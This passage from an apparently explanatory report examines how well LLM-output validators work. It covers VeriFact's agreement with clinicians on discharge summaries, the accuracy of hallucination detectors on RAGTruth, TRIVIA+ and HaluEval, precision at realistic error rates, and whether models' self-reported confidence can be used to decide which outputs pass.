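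As with SourceCheckup's judge, the comparison in these rows still favours VeriFact, because a majority vote is easier to match than one clinician's labels. When two clinicians agree and the third dissents, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. The agreement between pairs implies that the average clinician matched the reference label about 94% of the time on LLM-written claims and 92% on LLM-written sentences. These figures are too generous to the clinicians, because their own votes helped to set the reference label.

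A fair figure for a clinician probably lies between the two methods' results, which are 88.5% and 94% on claims and 84.7% and 92% on sentences. VeriFact is at the bottom of the first range and just above the top of the second. Its results come from the best of 72 combinations of settings, which the researchers compared on the same statements they used for the final scores. On text written by a model, VeriFact seems to agree with the consensus about as well as a clinician does, but the test doesn't show that it is better.

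*NEJM AI* published the final version of the study in December 2025. The matching data release, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) describe in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, has 13,070 statements and adds verdicts from other judges, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. The final percentages may therefore differ somewhat from the preprint's.

### Why high agreement can hide missed errors

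Most claims in an LLM-written summary are supported, so a validator can reach high agreement without catching mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a validator that catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 105 supported claims agrees with the reference 89% of the time. A validator that catches none and wrongly flags 60 supported claims also agrees 89% of the time, and a program that marks every claim as Supported agrees 95% of the time.

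The paper's statistics show that this is a real problem for VeriFact. Alongside simple agreement, Chung and colleagues report Gwet's AC1, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$AC1 = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

Here $p_a$ is the simple agreement, $q$ is the number of possible labels and $\pi_k$ is the average share of claims that received label $k$. For the clinicians' labels on LLM-written claims, $p_a$ is 0.885 and AC1 is 0.88. Both figures can be correct only if the clinicians labeled more than 90% of the claims Supported. A program that always answered Supported would therefore have agreed with a randomly chosen clinician more often than two clinicians agreed with each other.

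The same formula puts an upper limit on how many errors were flagged by both VeriFact and the reference labels. With the negative labels merged, VeriFact's best setting had 89.3% agreement and an AC1 of 0.88. Allowing for rounding, the share of claims flagged by VeriFact and the share flagged in the reference add up to at most about 16%. The two disagreed on 10.7% of claims, and each of those was flagged by only one of them. Claims flagged by both count twice in the sum, so they make up at most 2.7% of all claims. Of the claims flagged by either, no more than about one in five were flagged by both.

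Agreement also counts false acceptances and false rejections together. A hospital choosing a validator should ask for its *sensitivity* (the share of unsupported claims it catches) and the share of its flags that are correct. Chung and colleagues chart both for each label, but the abstract's comparison with clinicians uses only agreement.

The clinicians also had trouble agreeing on errors. Among the atomic claims from LLM-written summaries that at least one of them had marked Not Supported, agreement between pairs was only 34.0%. A two-to-one split counts as 33.3% agreement and a unanimous verdict as 100%, so the three can rarely have been unanimous. Selecting claims this way lowers the figure, because one clinician's mistake is enough to include a claim that the record supports. Even so, if all three had marked half of these claims Not Supported, agreement would have been at least 50%.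 Many of the reference labels for errors must therefore rest on a split vote, and some of VeriFact's apparent mistakes may be defensible.

### Evidence that the search does not find

The number of retrieved facts affected agreement more than any other setting. Agreement on LLM-written claims rose from 70.9% with five facts per claim to 88.8% with 50, and was still rising at 50, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. Since most claims were supported, most of the gain must have come from VeriFact accepting supported claims that it had rejected when its search missed the evidence.

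Retrieving more facts is a less reliable way to find contradictions than to confirm claims. Many different notes could confirm that a patient has a chronic lung disease, but showing that a claim is out of date may take one particular later note. VeriFact also searches for text that resembles the claim, which worked for the intubation because the nurses' notes used the same word. In the metformin example, a search based on "Latest HbA1c is 8.2%" would return blood sugar results and could easily miss the eGFR of 27.

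Limiting the search to the current hospital stay lowered agreement from 88.8% to 83.6%, even though Llama had written the summaries from that stay's notes alone. Notes from earlier stays therefore supplied some of the useful evidence. An old note is good enough evidence of a lifelong illness, but poor evidence of which medications a patient takes now.

VeriFact's verdict can change with how the same facts are presented. In another example from the paper, VeriFact checked the claim that taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone had caused a patient's altered mental state. The search returned seven facts, including one about the mix-up, two that gave an infection as the cause, and one that his pain medicines might have complicated his state. When VeriFact listed the facts by relevance, the verdict was Not Supported because the notes pointed to infection. When it listed them by date,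 with timestamps in place of relevance scores, the verdict was Supported. The stated reason was the note about the mix-up, but that note shows only that he took the pill, so Not Supported is the better answer.

Chung and colleagues conclude that the judge was generally insensitive to the order of the facts. This holds for sentences, where the best results for the two formats were 92.7% and 92.4%. For atomic claims, listing the facts by date raised the best result from 86.0% to 88.8%, even though that format gave the worse answer about Ambien. Swapping the order, as with the judge of credit card explanations, would expose claims like this one, where the answer depends on the order.

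*DOSSIER* describes a system that turns each claim into an SQL query on the patient's record instead of using this kind of search. Doctors can scan the returned rows even if they can't read SQL, and the system never sends clinical records to an LLM. A query should be more dependable for finding the latest HbA1c, because it can sort results by date. It would help less with finding the reason for an intubation, which may appear only in a nurse's free text.

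### Errors that splitting creates

One LLM-written summary listed a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and a transthoracic echocardiogram, and stated that they showed no evidence of an acute heart or lung problem, endocarditis (an infection of the heart's lining) or orbital cellulitis (an infection around the eye). From this, the model extracted the claim that the echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart, so it can't detect an eye infection.

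Four tests and three findings make 12 pairs, and readers of the original sentence have to work out which ones make sense. If VeriFact rejects a nonsensical pair, someone has to investigate an error that the summary may not contain. Accepting the pair raises the score even though the claim gives the doctor no information.

Whole sentences avoid these false pairings, but VeriFact gives each sentence a single verdict, even if it contains both a supported claim and an unsupported one. That probably helps explain why clinicians agreed less often on sentences than on atomic claims.

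The splitting step can also turn a guess into a fact. The model's instructions define an atomic claim as an assertion that may be factual or "a hypothesis posed by the text", and VeriFact uses the same instructions for the patient's notes. In the Ambien example, one extracted fact reads that the patient's altered mental state was "likely related to infection", while another reads that it "was from infection". The model is instructed to keep each claim's context, but if it drops a "possible" or a "likely", later checks will treat the doctor's suspicion as established.

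VeriFact also treats plans as claims, as in the metformin example. It marked the cholangitis patient's plan for a repeat ERCP in four weeks as Supported, and it would have done the same if a doctor had mistakenly written "four weeks" instead of "four days" in the record.

### What the record leaves out or gets wrong

VeriFact treats the patient's record as complete. The clinicians who wrote the original summaries had talked to patients and seen notes that are missing from MIMIC-III, so some of what they wrote had no support in the database. With the negative labels merged, VeriFact's best agreement was 79.2% on claims from the clinicians' summaries and 89.3% on claims from the LLM's.

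This also affects LLM-written drafts, because doctors edit them. If a patient mentions at the bedside that she stopped taking a drug last month, and her doctor corrects the draft, VeriFact may flag the correction and pass the original error. Summaries for new patients whose earlier records haven't been imported will also get many Not Addressed verdicts. Doctors need to be able to overrule such flags, but they may stop reading the flags if they have to do this often.

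VeriFact can't detect omissions, because it checks only the claims in the summary. In the test, Llama cut each note to at most four sentences and then repeatedly merged and shortened the results. The LLM-written summaries had a median of 164 words, compared with 334 for the human-written ones. If a summary left out a penicillin allergy, VeriFact would have no claim about it to check and the score would not change. The score can even rise when a summary contains fewer claims, as VERITYGATE's survival rate can.

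Under its instructions, the judge must also treat the retrieved facts as "correct and the source of truth", and it has no rule for facts that conflict. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that records contain misdiagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated text copied forward. When a doctor writes a new note to correct an earlier error, the old note stays in the database, where the search can still find it.

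A mistake filed in a patient's record can later count as support for the same mistake in a new summary. Suppose that VeriFact had missed the mistake about the intubation, the hospital had filed the summary, and the man came back two years later. A model summarising his history reads the old summary and writes that doctors once intubated him because of septic shock. VeriFact checks this claim against facts from his record, including those in the old summary. (In the test, the researchers removed only the discharge summary for the latest stay.) When VeriFact searches for text that resembles the claim, the old error is likely to rank near the top because the wording is nearly the same. The nurses' notes still give the real reason, but they may rank lower, and the judge has no instruction to prefer them.

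Each new copy makes the error look better supported. VeriFact removes duplicate facts only if they match exactly. In the cholangitis example, the judge received one fact that staff had intubated the patient "for the procedure" and another that they had done so "for the procedures". When the judge accepted the claim about the man's lung disease, its stated reason was that multiple entries, from both nurses and doctors, supported it. The stated reason would have been the same if all those entries had been copied from one mistaken note.

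VeriFact's database has most of what it needs to prevent this. It stores the note type, author type and date with each fact, and it can restrict a search to a single hospital stay. But it lacks a label that would let later checks leave model-written text out of the evidence. The label would have to stay on a draft after a doctor has edited and signed it, since a signature doesn't show that the doctor checked every sentence. When staff correct an error, they could also mark the old fact as withdrawn so that later searches skip it.

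## How well detectors find unsupported and contradictory claims: RAGTruth and TRIVIA+

VeriFact's judge is one of many tools that compare a model's claims with evidence. Researchers call these tools hallucination detectors and mostly test them on *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ are public collections of RAG answers in which people have marked the content that the passages don't support, so researchers can compare a detector's verdicts with those marks.

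### Four kinds of detector

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy on free trials. The trial lasts 14 days, and eligible users can request one seven-day extension. Only new users who have verified their identity are eligible, and paid plans don't qualify. A chatbot summarises this policy and adds that the trial includes priority email support.

A *natural language inference* (NLI) classifier reads two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For the policy and the email claim, its output might look like this (the numbers are invented):

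| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.02 |
| Contradiction | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.93 |

The policy doesn't mention email, so the claim doesn't contradict it. A validator that blocks only contradictions would accept the claim, and customers would expect a service that may not exist. To accept only supported claims, the validator has to require a high entailment probability, which this claim doesn't have.

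Trained fact-checkers are models trained on labelled examples of supported and unsupported text. MiniCheck scores how well a document supports a sentence. LettuceDetect uses the source and the answer together to label each token of the answer, so it can highlight an unsupported phrase such as "priority email support" inside a long sentence. An LLM judge needs no special training, only a prompt containing the source, the answer and instructions.

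Other methods check a claim without comparing it directly with the source. SelfCheckGPT, for example, has a model answer the same question several times and treats disagreement as a sign of error. If only one answer in ten mentions email support, it treats that claim as suspicious, but it will miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tests a method that removes the source. A language model calculates how probable each of a finished sentence's $n$ tokens is, first with the retrieved passages and then without them. The *gap* is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

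$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p_i^{\text{with}}}{p_i^{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose each token of "The trial lasts 14 days" has a probability of 0.8 with the policy and 0.2 without it. The gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If each token of the email sentence has a probability of 0.3 with the policy and 0.25 without it, the gap is only about 0.18, which suggests that the sentence doesn't depend on the policy. However, a supported sentence can also have a low gap if the model learned the fact in training.

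Bouke ran all of these methods except LettuceDetect and SelfCheckGPT on the same sentences. The table gives each detector's *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one (guessing would score 0.5).

| Method | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| Removing the source | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
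| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge did best on all three, but on RAGTruth it used about 28 times as much computation as MiniCheck for a gain of 0.022. The short answers were hard for every method. Bouke had to cut off the context in roughly a quarter of those cases, so some of the evidence may have been missing.

### Artificial errors and real ones

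*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, May 2026) introduced TRIVIA+. The Amazon researchers took questions and passages from five existing datasets and collected answers from three models. Trained annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (such as a remark that the answer is based on the article). One contradicted or unmentioned claim makes the whole answer count as an error.

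This is a strict standard. In an example from the annotators' guidelines, an answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar. That is true, but the article doesn't mention it, so the correct label is "not mentioned".

Of the 3,224 answers, 35% contain an error. The rate would probably be lower for randomly chosen questions, because Chen and colleagues favoured questions where a model's answer shared few words with the reference answer.

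They report each detector's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that really contain an error, and its *recall*, the share of answers with errors that it flags. The *F1* score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector with 90% precision and 10% recall scores only 0.18. These are the F1 scores on TRIVIA+ and three other datasets:

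| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| Judge with three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| Judge with optimised prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.645 | 0.670 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | – | 0.663 |

The judge and this version of SelfCheckGPT both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may well score higher. The figures for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose both detectors' thresholds using the test data.

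Every detector scored above 0.8 on HaluEval and below 0.7 on the other datasets. HaluEval's errors are artificial because researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write wrong answers. Those datasets contain errors that models made while trying to answer correctly. Chen and colleagues conclude that artificial errors are easier to detect.

But the datasets also contain different shares of errors. Half of HaluEval's answers are wrong, compared with about 18% of RAGTruth's test answers, a share calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. When errors are rarer, false alarms make up more of the flags, which lowers precision and F1 even if the detector flags the same shares of good and wrong answers. The next table shows each detector's false alarm rate (the share of good answers it flags) and the F1 it would have if half the answers in every dataset were wrong, both calculated from the published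 figures.

| Detector | Dataset | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 if half are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | HaluEval | 87% | 24% | 0.83 |
| LLM judge | RAGTruth | 86% | 20% | 0.83 |
| LLM judge | TRIVIA+ | 82% | 29% | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned model | HaluEval | 99% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned model | RAGTruth | 70% | 9% | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned model | TRIVIA+ | 77% | 30% | 0.75 |

The judge was no better at detecting HaluEval's artificial errors than RAGTruth's real ones. Its drop in F1 from 0.825 to 0.617 comes entirely from the different mix of answers in the two datasets. Most of the fine-tuned model's advantage on HaluEval does not come from that difference.

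A likely explanation is that the fine-tuned model learned to recognise the style of the wrong answers. A model told to write a wrong answer may write differently from one told to write a correct one. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers using another model's internal representations, the errors in HaluEval were separate from the good answers, while in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ the two were mixed together. They also point out that a model asked to write a wrong answer sometimes writes a correct one. If HaluEval contains many of these mislabelled answers, a detector that agrees with 99.6% of its labels can't be judging only whether the answers are true.

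Test results also depend on how researchers create the errors. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The detectors flagged none of the good answers when the researchers created errors by swapping answers between questions, but they flagged all of the good answers on HaluEval. HaluEval's errors are on the right topic. The paper treats them as real, but they are also artificial.

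Artificial errors aren't always easier to detect than real ones. For fake citations, *HALLMARK* (2026) found similar detection rates for artificial and real errors, though its real set had only 108 entries and the paper doesn't claim the two are equivalent. Belikova and Rykov argue in *Mycelium* (2026) that a score always describes the combination of a detector and a benchmark. A developer choosing a detector should therefore test it on errors from the model it will be checking.

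### Long sources and unreliable labels

The passages in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters, compared with about 340 in HaluEval, and the longest has 94,000. All the detectors did worse on passages over 5,000 characters (only about two pages) than on those under 1,000. The judge's F1 fell least, from 0.712 to 0.621, and SelfCheckGPT's fell most, from 0.739 to 0.508. The fine-tuned model's fell from 0.725 to 0.504, perhaps partly because the researchers had dropped the longest 16% of its training examples. Some of these drops could again come from a different share of errors among the long passages.

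People also find these claims hard to identify. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, which is why Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per sentence. Some labels will still be wrong after the voting, so even a perfect detector would probably score below 1.

Labeling the test data with an LLM is cheaper, but it can make a judge look much better than it is. The judge given three examples had an F1 of 0.929 against an LLM's labels and 0.692 against the human labels. The judge and the labeling LLM presumably made many of the same mistakes, which then counted as correct. A company that tests its judge this way could deploy a poor validator.

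### RAGTruth's missing errors

RAGTruth contains news summaries, descriptions of structured data and answers to questions, all written by six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Annotators marked the exact words that were wrong. They labelled each marked passage as *conflict* if it contradicts the source or *baseless* if it adds something the source doesn't contain, and as either evident or subtle.

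Baseless content is more common than conflicts and takes up more space, since a conflict may be a single wrong number. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that 849 of 1,959 answers from the smallest Llama 2 model contained baseless content and 603 contained a conflict. The counts fall to 338 and 137 when limited to answers with at least a tenth of their text marked.

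The original annotators seem to have missed many errors. Yu and colleagues report that when other annotators reviewed 408 of the answers, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Part of this increase may reflect a stricter standard. Yu and colleagues then revised the labels for the whole test set of 2,675 answers and found errors in 676 answers that previously had none marked.

LettuceDetect's recall is much lower when measured against the new labels. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the original labels and reports recall of 75.0% on question answering and 55.9% on summaries. On the 408 relabelled answers from the same two tasks, Yu and colleagues measured recall of 23.3%, although 92.1% of LettuceDetect's flags were correct. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original training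 labels, so it may have learned to ignore the kinds of errors that the annotators ignored.

LLM judges may instead flag too many correct answers. Under the original labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 97.5% of the faulty answers to questions, but only 30.1% of its flags were correct. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors that the annotators missed.

Yu and colleagues' own detector, RT4CHART, splits an answer into claims and has a small model, GPT-4o mini, check each one against parts of the source and then the whole source. On the 408 answers, it had an F1 of 0.776, compared with 0.727 when a single prompt asked GPT-4o mini to find the errors. Yu and colleagues describe RT4CHART's score as 83% better than the strongest baseline, but they didn't count the single prompt as a baseline. The extra steps helped more with locating the errors. RT4CHART scored 0.404 for overlap between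 the text it flagged and the text the annotators had marked, while the single prompt scored 0.081.

The revised labels for the full test set may also favour detectors of this kind. People reviewed only the answers where an LLM disagreed with the original labels, so errors that both the LLM and the original annotators missed would stay unmarked. However, a check of 70 answers outside the review found that the labels were more than 98% accurate.

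### Finding contradictions

Some detectors find content with no basis in the source much more easily than content that conflicts with it. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, trained a model to hide each word of an answer and look for a match in the source. In a manual check, their detector missed 12 of 71 baseless words but 32 of 41 conflicting ones. In one of their examples, an answer says a law applies to employers with "twenty" or more employees, but the source has "four to fifteen". A method that looks for a match may find one, because the source has a number in the same place.

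A version of Bouke's detector that also uses the sentence's length and overall probability identified the two types about equally well, with AUCs of 0.777 for evident conflicts and 0.770 for baseless content. This is likely because a contradictory source makes "twenty" less probable, so the gap stays low or turns negative.

RT4CHART reports contradictions separately. On the full relabelled test set, it flagged 92.0% of the answers with any kind of error but detected a contradiction in only 40.9% of the answers that contained one. It may have flagged many of the other contradictory answers as baseless. A validator that blocks both kinds of error would still stop those answers, but one that blocks only contradictions would let them through.

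*Negation.* A conflict can depend on one word. In the free-trial example, "verification is not required" shares nearly all its words with the policy but means the opposite. A model can also wrongly deny that the source contains something. In an example from Vukovic and colleagues, a model answered that the cost of adding a second floor could not be determined from the passages, although they gave a typical range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A chatbot would make the same mistake if it told a doctor that there was no kidney result on file when there was one, and catching that mistake would require searching the whole chart.

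A detector has to compare words such as "today" with the date of the source. One answer in the TRIVIA+ guidelines gives a share price for "today, August 08, 2024", but the article is dated 1 August. A detector given only the price, without the date at the top of the page, may wrongly accept the answer.

*Numbers and units.* In one RAGTruth source, an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew. The model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Both 100 and 5 appear in the source, so checking that each number exists would miss the error. Units and dosing frequency cause similar problems. 1.5 g and 1,500 mg are the same dose, but 1,500 mg a day is very different from 1,500 mg with each meal. If the dose and frequency are in separate fields, code can convert the units, which is safer than relying on a detector to catch the difference in prose.

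Detectors can misjudge claims that depend on conditions or exceptions. If a chatbot tells a verified new user that she can have a 21-day free trial, a detector that reads only the sentence about the 14-day trial will see a contradiction, even though the extension makes the claim correct. If the chatbot promises 21 days to everyone, the detector may wrongly accept the claim because the sentence about extensions seems to support it. It has to find the eligibility rule to catch the error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that RT4CHART can also miss changes in certainty. In one case, a fraternity would have to establish damages to sue a magazine, according to the source, but the model wrote that the fraternity could not demonstrate financial harm.

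Some claims are contradicted only by several statements taken together. An eGFR of 27 doesn't by itself contradict "This patient can keep taking metformin", and neither does the American label, which doesn't mention this patient, but together they rule the claim out. A detector that compares the claim with one passage at a time would find it neither supported nor contradicted both times. RT4CHART's second check, against the whole source, is meant to catch such cases. On the 408 answers, it raised recall from 65.5% to 71.8% with almost no loss of precision, but on the larger set it left the overall F1 unchanged.

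NLI classifiers can also flag contradictions that aren't there. *LegalWiz* (2025) tested detectors on legal documents with inserted contradictions. For contradictions within a single document, the NLI classifier had 81.6% recall but only 37.3% precision, so nearly two thirds of its flags were wrong. An LLM judge had 76.3% recall and 74.4% precision. The classifier may have raised so many false flags because contracts contain many clauses that appear to conflict when one is actually an exception to the other.

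### When the sources disagree

The detectors described so far mostly assume that the evidence is consistent. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which retrieval returned contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the questions were unambiguous. It also cites a 2024 finding that leading models often ignored such conflicts and gave overconfident answers.

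The American and Canadian metformin labels, for example, set different kidney limits. If a search returns both and a patient's results fall between the two limits, one label supports the claim that the patient can take the drug and the other contradicts it. When RT4CHART checks a source in parts, it marks a claim as contradicted if any part contradicts it, no matter how many parts support it. Its final check can overturn that result but still has to choose a single verdict. Yu and colleagues found that RT4CHART can wrongly flag good answers when the source conflicts with itself.

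People also need a rule for such cases. Under the TRIVIA+ guidelines, annotators should consider where information comes from, how recent it is and how authoritative the source is. VeriFact's judge had no such rule. For a drug label, the country matters most, so a newer Canadian label shouldn't override an American one for a patient in Boston.

*ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that checks the retrieved passages for conflicts before the model answers. On a dataset with constructed conflicts, the system detected them with an F1 of 88.7%, compared with 58.6% for a baseline. On two datasets that the paper describes as naturally occurring, answer correctness, as scored by an LLM judge, rose by 5.8 and 5.3 percentage points. Some of that gain came from notes that the system adds to its answers. With the notes removed, and on cautious assumptions, the gains across the datasets were between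 3.1 and 3.7 points.

Deleting the passages that disagree is a poor solution. In the same tests, Self-RAG, which filters what it retrieves, scored 47.8% on one dataset, slightly below ordinary RAG's 49.2%. The paper suggests that Self-RAG removed too much contradictory evidence. A detector that returned "sources disagree", along with both passages, would be more useful to a doctor than either verdict alone.

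### What happens at realistic error rates

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported, using a detector with 70% recall and a 10% false alarm rate.

| | Unsupported | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 |
| Passed | 15 | 855 |

Only 35 of the 130 flags are correct, so precision is 27% and F1 is 0.39. On a benchmark where half the claims are unsupported, the same detector would have 88% precision and an F1 of 0.78, so a hospital that had seen only the benchmark result would expect far more of the flags to be correct.

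The detector could still be worth using if the hospital can accept the 15 errors that the detector misses. VeriFact's clinicians needed 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that rate, checking all 1,000 claims would take 40 hours, while checking only the 130 flagged ones would take a little over five.

Precision also changes when the hospital switches to a model with a different error rate. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the share of answers with errors in RAGTruth's question-answering portion ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model. If Chen and colleagues' judge kept its RAGTruth recall and false alarm rate on both models' answers, 81% of its flags would be correct for Llama 2 but only 16% for GPT-4. Switching to the more accurate model would make the detector look worse, and staff might start to ignore its flags.

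Errors can be even rarer. In *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 real peer reviews of papers submitted to a 2024 AI conference and found 20 hallucinations, or 1.7%. The hospital's detector would catch 14 of them and wrongly flag about 114 other reviews, so only about one in nine flags would be correct.

In the hospital's example, 855 of the 870 claims that pass are supported, or about 98%. But if a summary has 20 claims that all pass, and each is independently supported with probability 0.98, the probability that all 20 are supported is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. About one such summary in three would contain at least one unsupported claim.

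The calculation assumes that an error in one claim doesn't make an error in another more likely. In practice, a model that misreads one lab result may base several claims on it, and SourceCheckup's results suggested that unsupported statements cluster. At the same 2% error rate, 98% of summaries would be fully right if all the errors fell in a few completely wrong summaries, and 60% would be fully right if no summary had more than one error. The 67% is therefore close to the worst case for the number of summaries with errors. When errors cluster, fewer summaries are affected, but each contains more errors on average.

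False alarms also add up across claims, because RT4CHART flags a whole answer if any claim in it fails. If it wrongly flags 10% of accurate claims and its mistakes are independent, an accurate summary of 20 claims would pass only 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). A hospital that blocked every flagged summary would block most of its accurate ones, so it would do better to show the doctor the flagged claims beside the evidence.

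## Whether confidence can decide what passes: a test on 100 choices

Checking every claim against a patient's chart takes a lot of work, so many systems instead have the model rate its confidence in its own answer. The software accepts a record if its `confidence` field is above a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), for example, describes an insurance prototype that filters out extracted data with a confidence below 0.7, a default that the insurer can change. This design works only if wrong records tend to get lower ratings than right ones.

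### What "confidence" can mean

*Stated confidence* is the number the model writes when asked how confident it is, such as the 0.92 in the metformin record. The model generates this number the same way it generates the dose, so it need not match how often the model is right.

*Token probability* is the probability that the model assigned to its answer, among the possible alternatives, before the software picked one. Schema enforcement can inflate it, as in the earlier three-token example, so a developer needs the probability from before masking. Many hosted services don't provide token probabilities. If the model reasons before answering, the answer mostly repeats a conclusion it has already written, so its probability may be high even if the reasoning was poor.

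To measure *sampling agreement*, the software repeats the question, as SelfCheckGPT does, and calculates the share of answers that match the most common one. If eight of ten answers are `increase_dose`, the agreement is 0.8. Developers used to use a temperature setting to control how much the answers varied, but *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejects this setting, so the provider decides how random the samples are.

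*Stability under rewording* is how often the answer survives a change that shouldn't matter, such as listing the options in a different order.

All four describe the model's behaviour and add no facts about the patient. All four could be high for the metformin record even if the model never considered the kidneys.

*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) tested confidence measures on values extracted from business documents. At practical thresholds, stated confidence, token probability and sampling agreement each let nearly everything through. The paper's system adds outside information, including scan quality and a second, differently structured reading of the document. In its highest confidence band, 99.1% of the values were right, compared with about 73% overall.

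### Calibration, and what an average hides

Suppose a clinic has 500 old recommendations that doctors have marked right or wrong. The model gave 200 of them a confidence of 0.9 or higher, with an average of 0.94. Of those 200, 156 (78%) are right, which is 16 points below the model's average confidence. The other 300 have an average confidence of 0.75, and 225 of them are right, which is also 75%.

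*Expected calibration error* (ECE) combines these gaps. It sorts the records into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of records in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. For the clinic, this gives 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.064.

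That would be a good score for a current model. But if the clinic accepts only records marked 0.9 or higher, 22% of the accepted records will be wrong, compared with 23.8% if it accepts all 500. The threshold would send 300 records to doctors but barely lower the error rate among the accepted records, because the model is right about equally often above and below it. A model that writes 0.8 on every record and is right 80% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0, but no threshold can separate its correct records from its wrong ones.

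*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of all answers that are both wrong and above the threshold, which is closer to what a validator needs. For the clinic, this share is 44 out of 500, or 8.8%.

### How well current models are calibrated

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical exams, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

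| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but much more overconfident. The average expected calibration error (ECE) across the models ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

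Some of this error is due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model that reports 95% confidence on 60 questions, 85% on 30 and 70% on 10 would typically have an ECE of about 0.04 on those 100 questions, because its accuracy in each bin will rarely match its confidence exactly. The skin result may therefore be about as good as a test this small can show. The preventive medicine result is too high for chance to explain, and a hospital that knew only the overall figure would miss it.

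Tahermazandarani and colleagues used 500 questions from the same collection to test whether confidence falls when information is missing. They first added warnings, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-5, the only one of the five models with reasonably good calibration, stayed between 82% and 84% accurate, and its confidence was slightly below that. But the warnings didn't remove any information from the questions, so a model that ignored them wasn't necessarily wrong. In a harder test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models kept choosing one of the remaining wrong options with high confidence. A model faces the same situation when a schema leaves out the right action.

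*A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* comes closer to testing advice than exam questions do, because it used data from real patients with hip impingement, a condition in which the bones of the joint press against each other. GPT-5's confidence closely tracked its accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported confidence was medium even when its answers were right, while DeepSeek-R1's was sometimes high for conclusions based on faulty reasoning. A clinic that set a confidence threshold for one of these models and then switched to another could end up reviewing almost everything or passing confident mistakes.

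Some newer models are in ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), *ConfidenceBench*, which has 200 private questions on subjects such as arithmetic and spatial puzzles. A quarter are unknowable without having seen a particular object, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid. The main measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

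$$\bar{B} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

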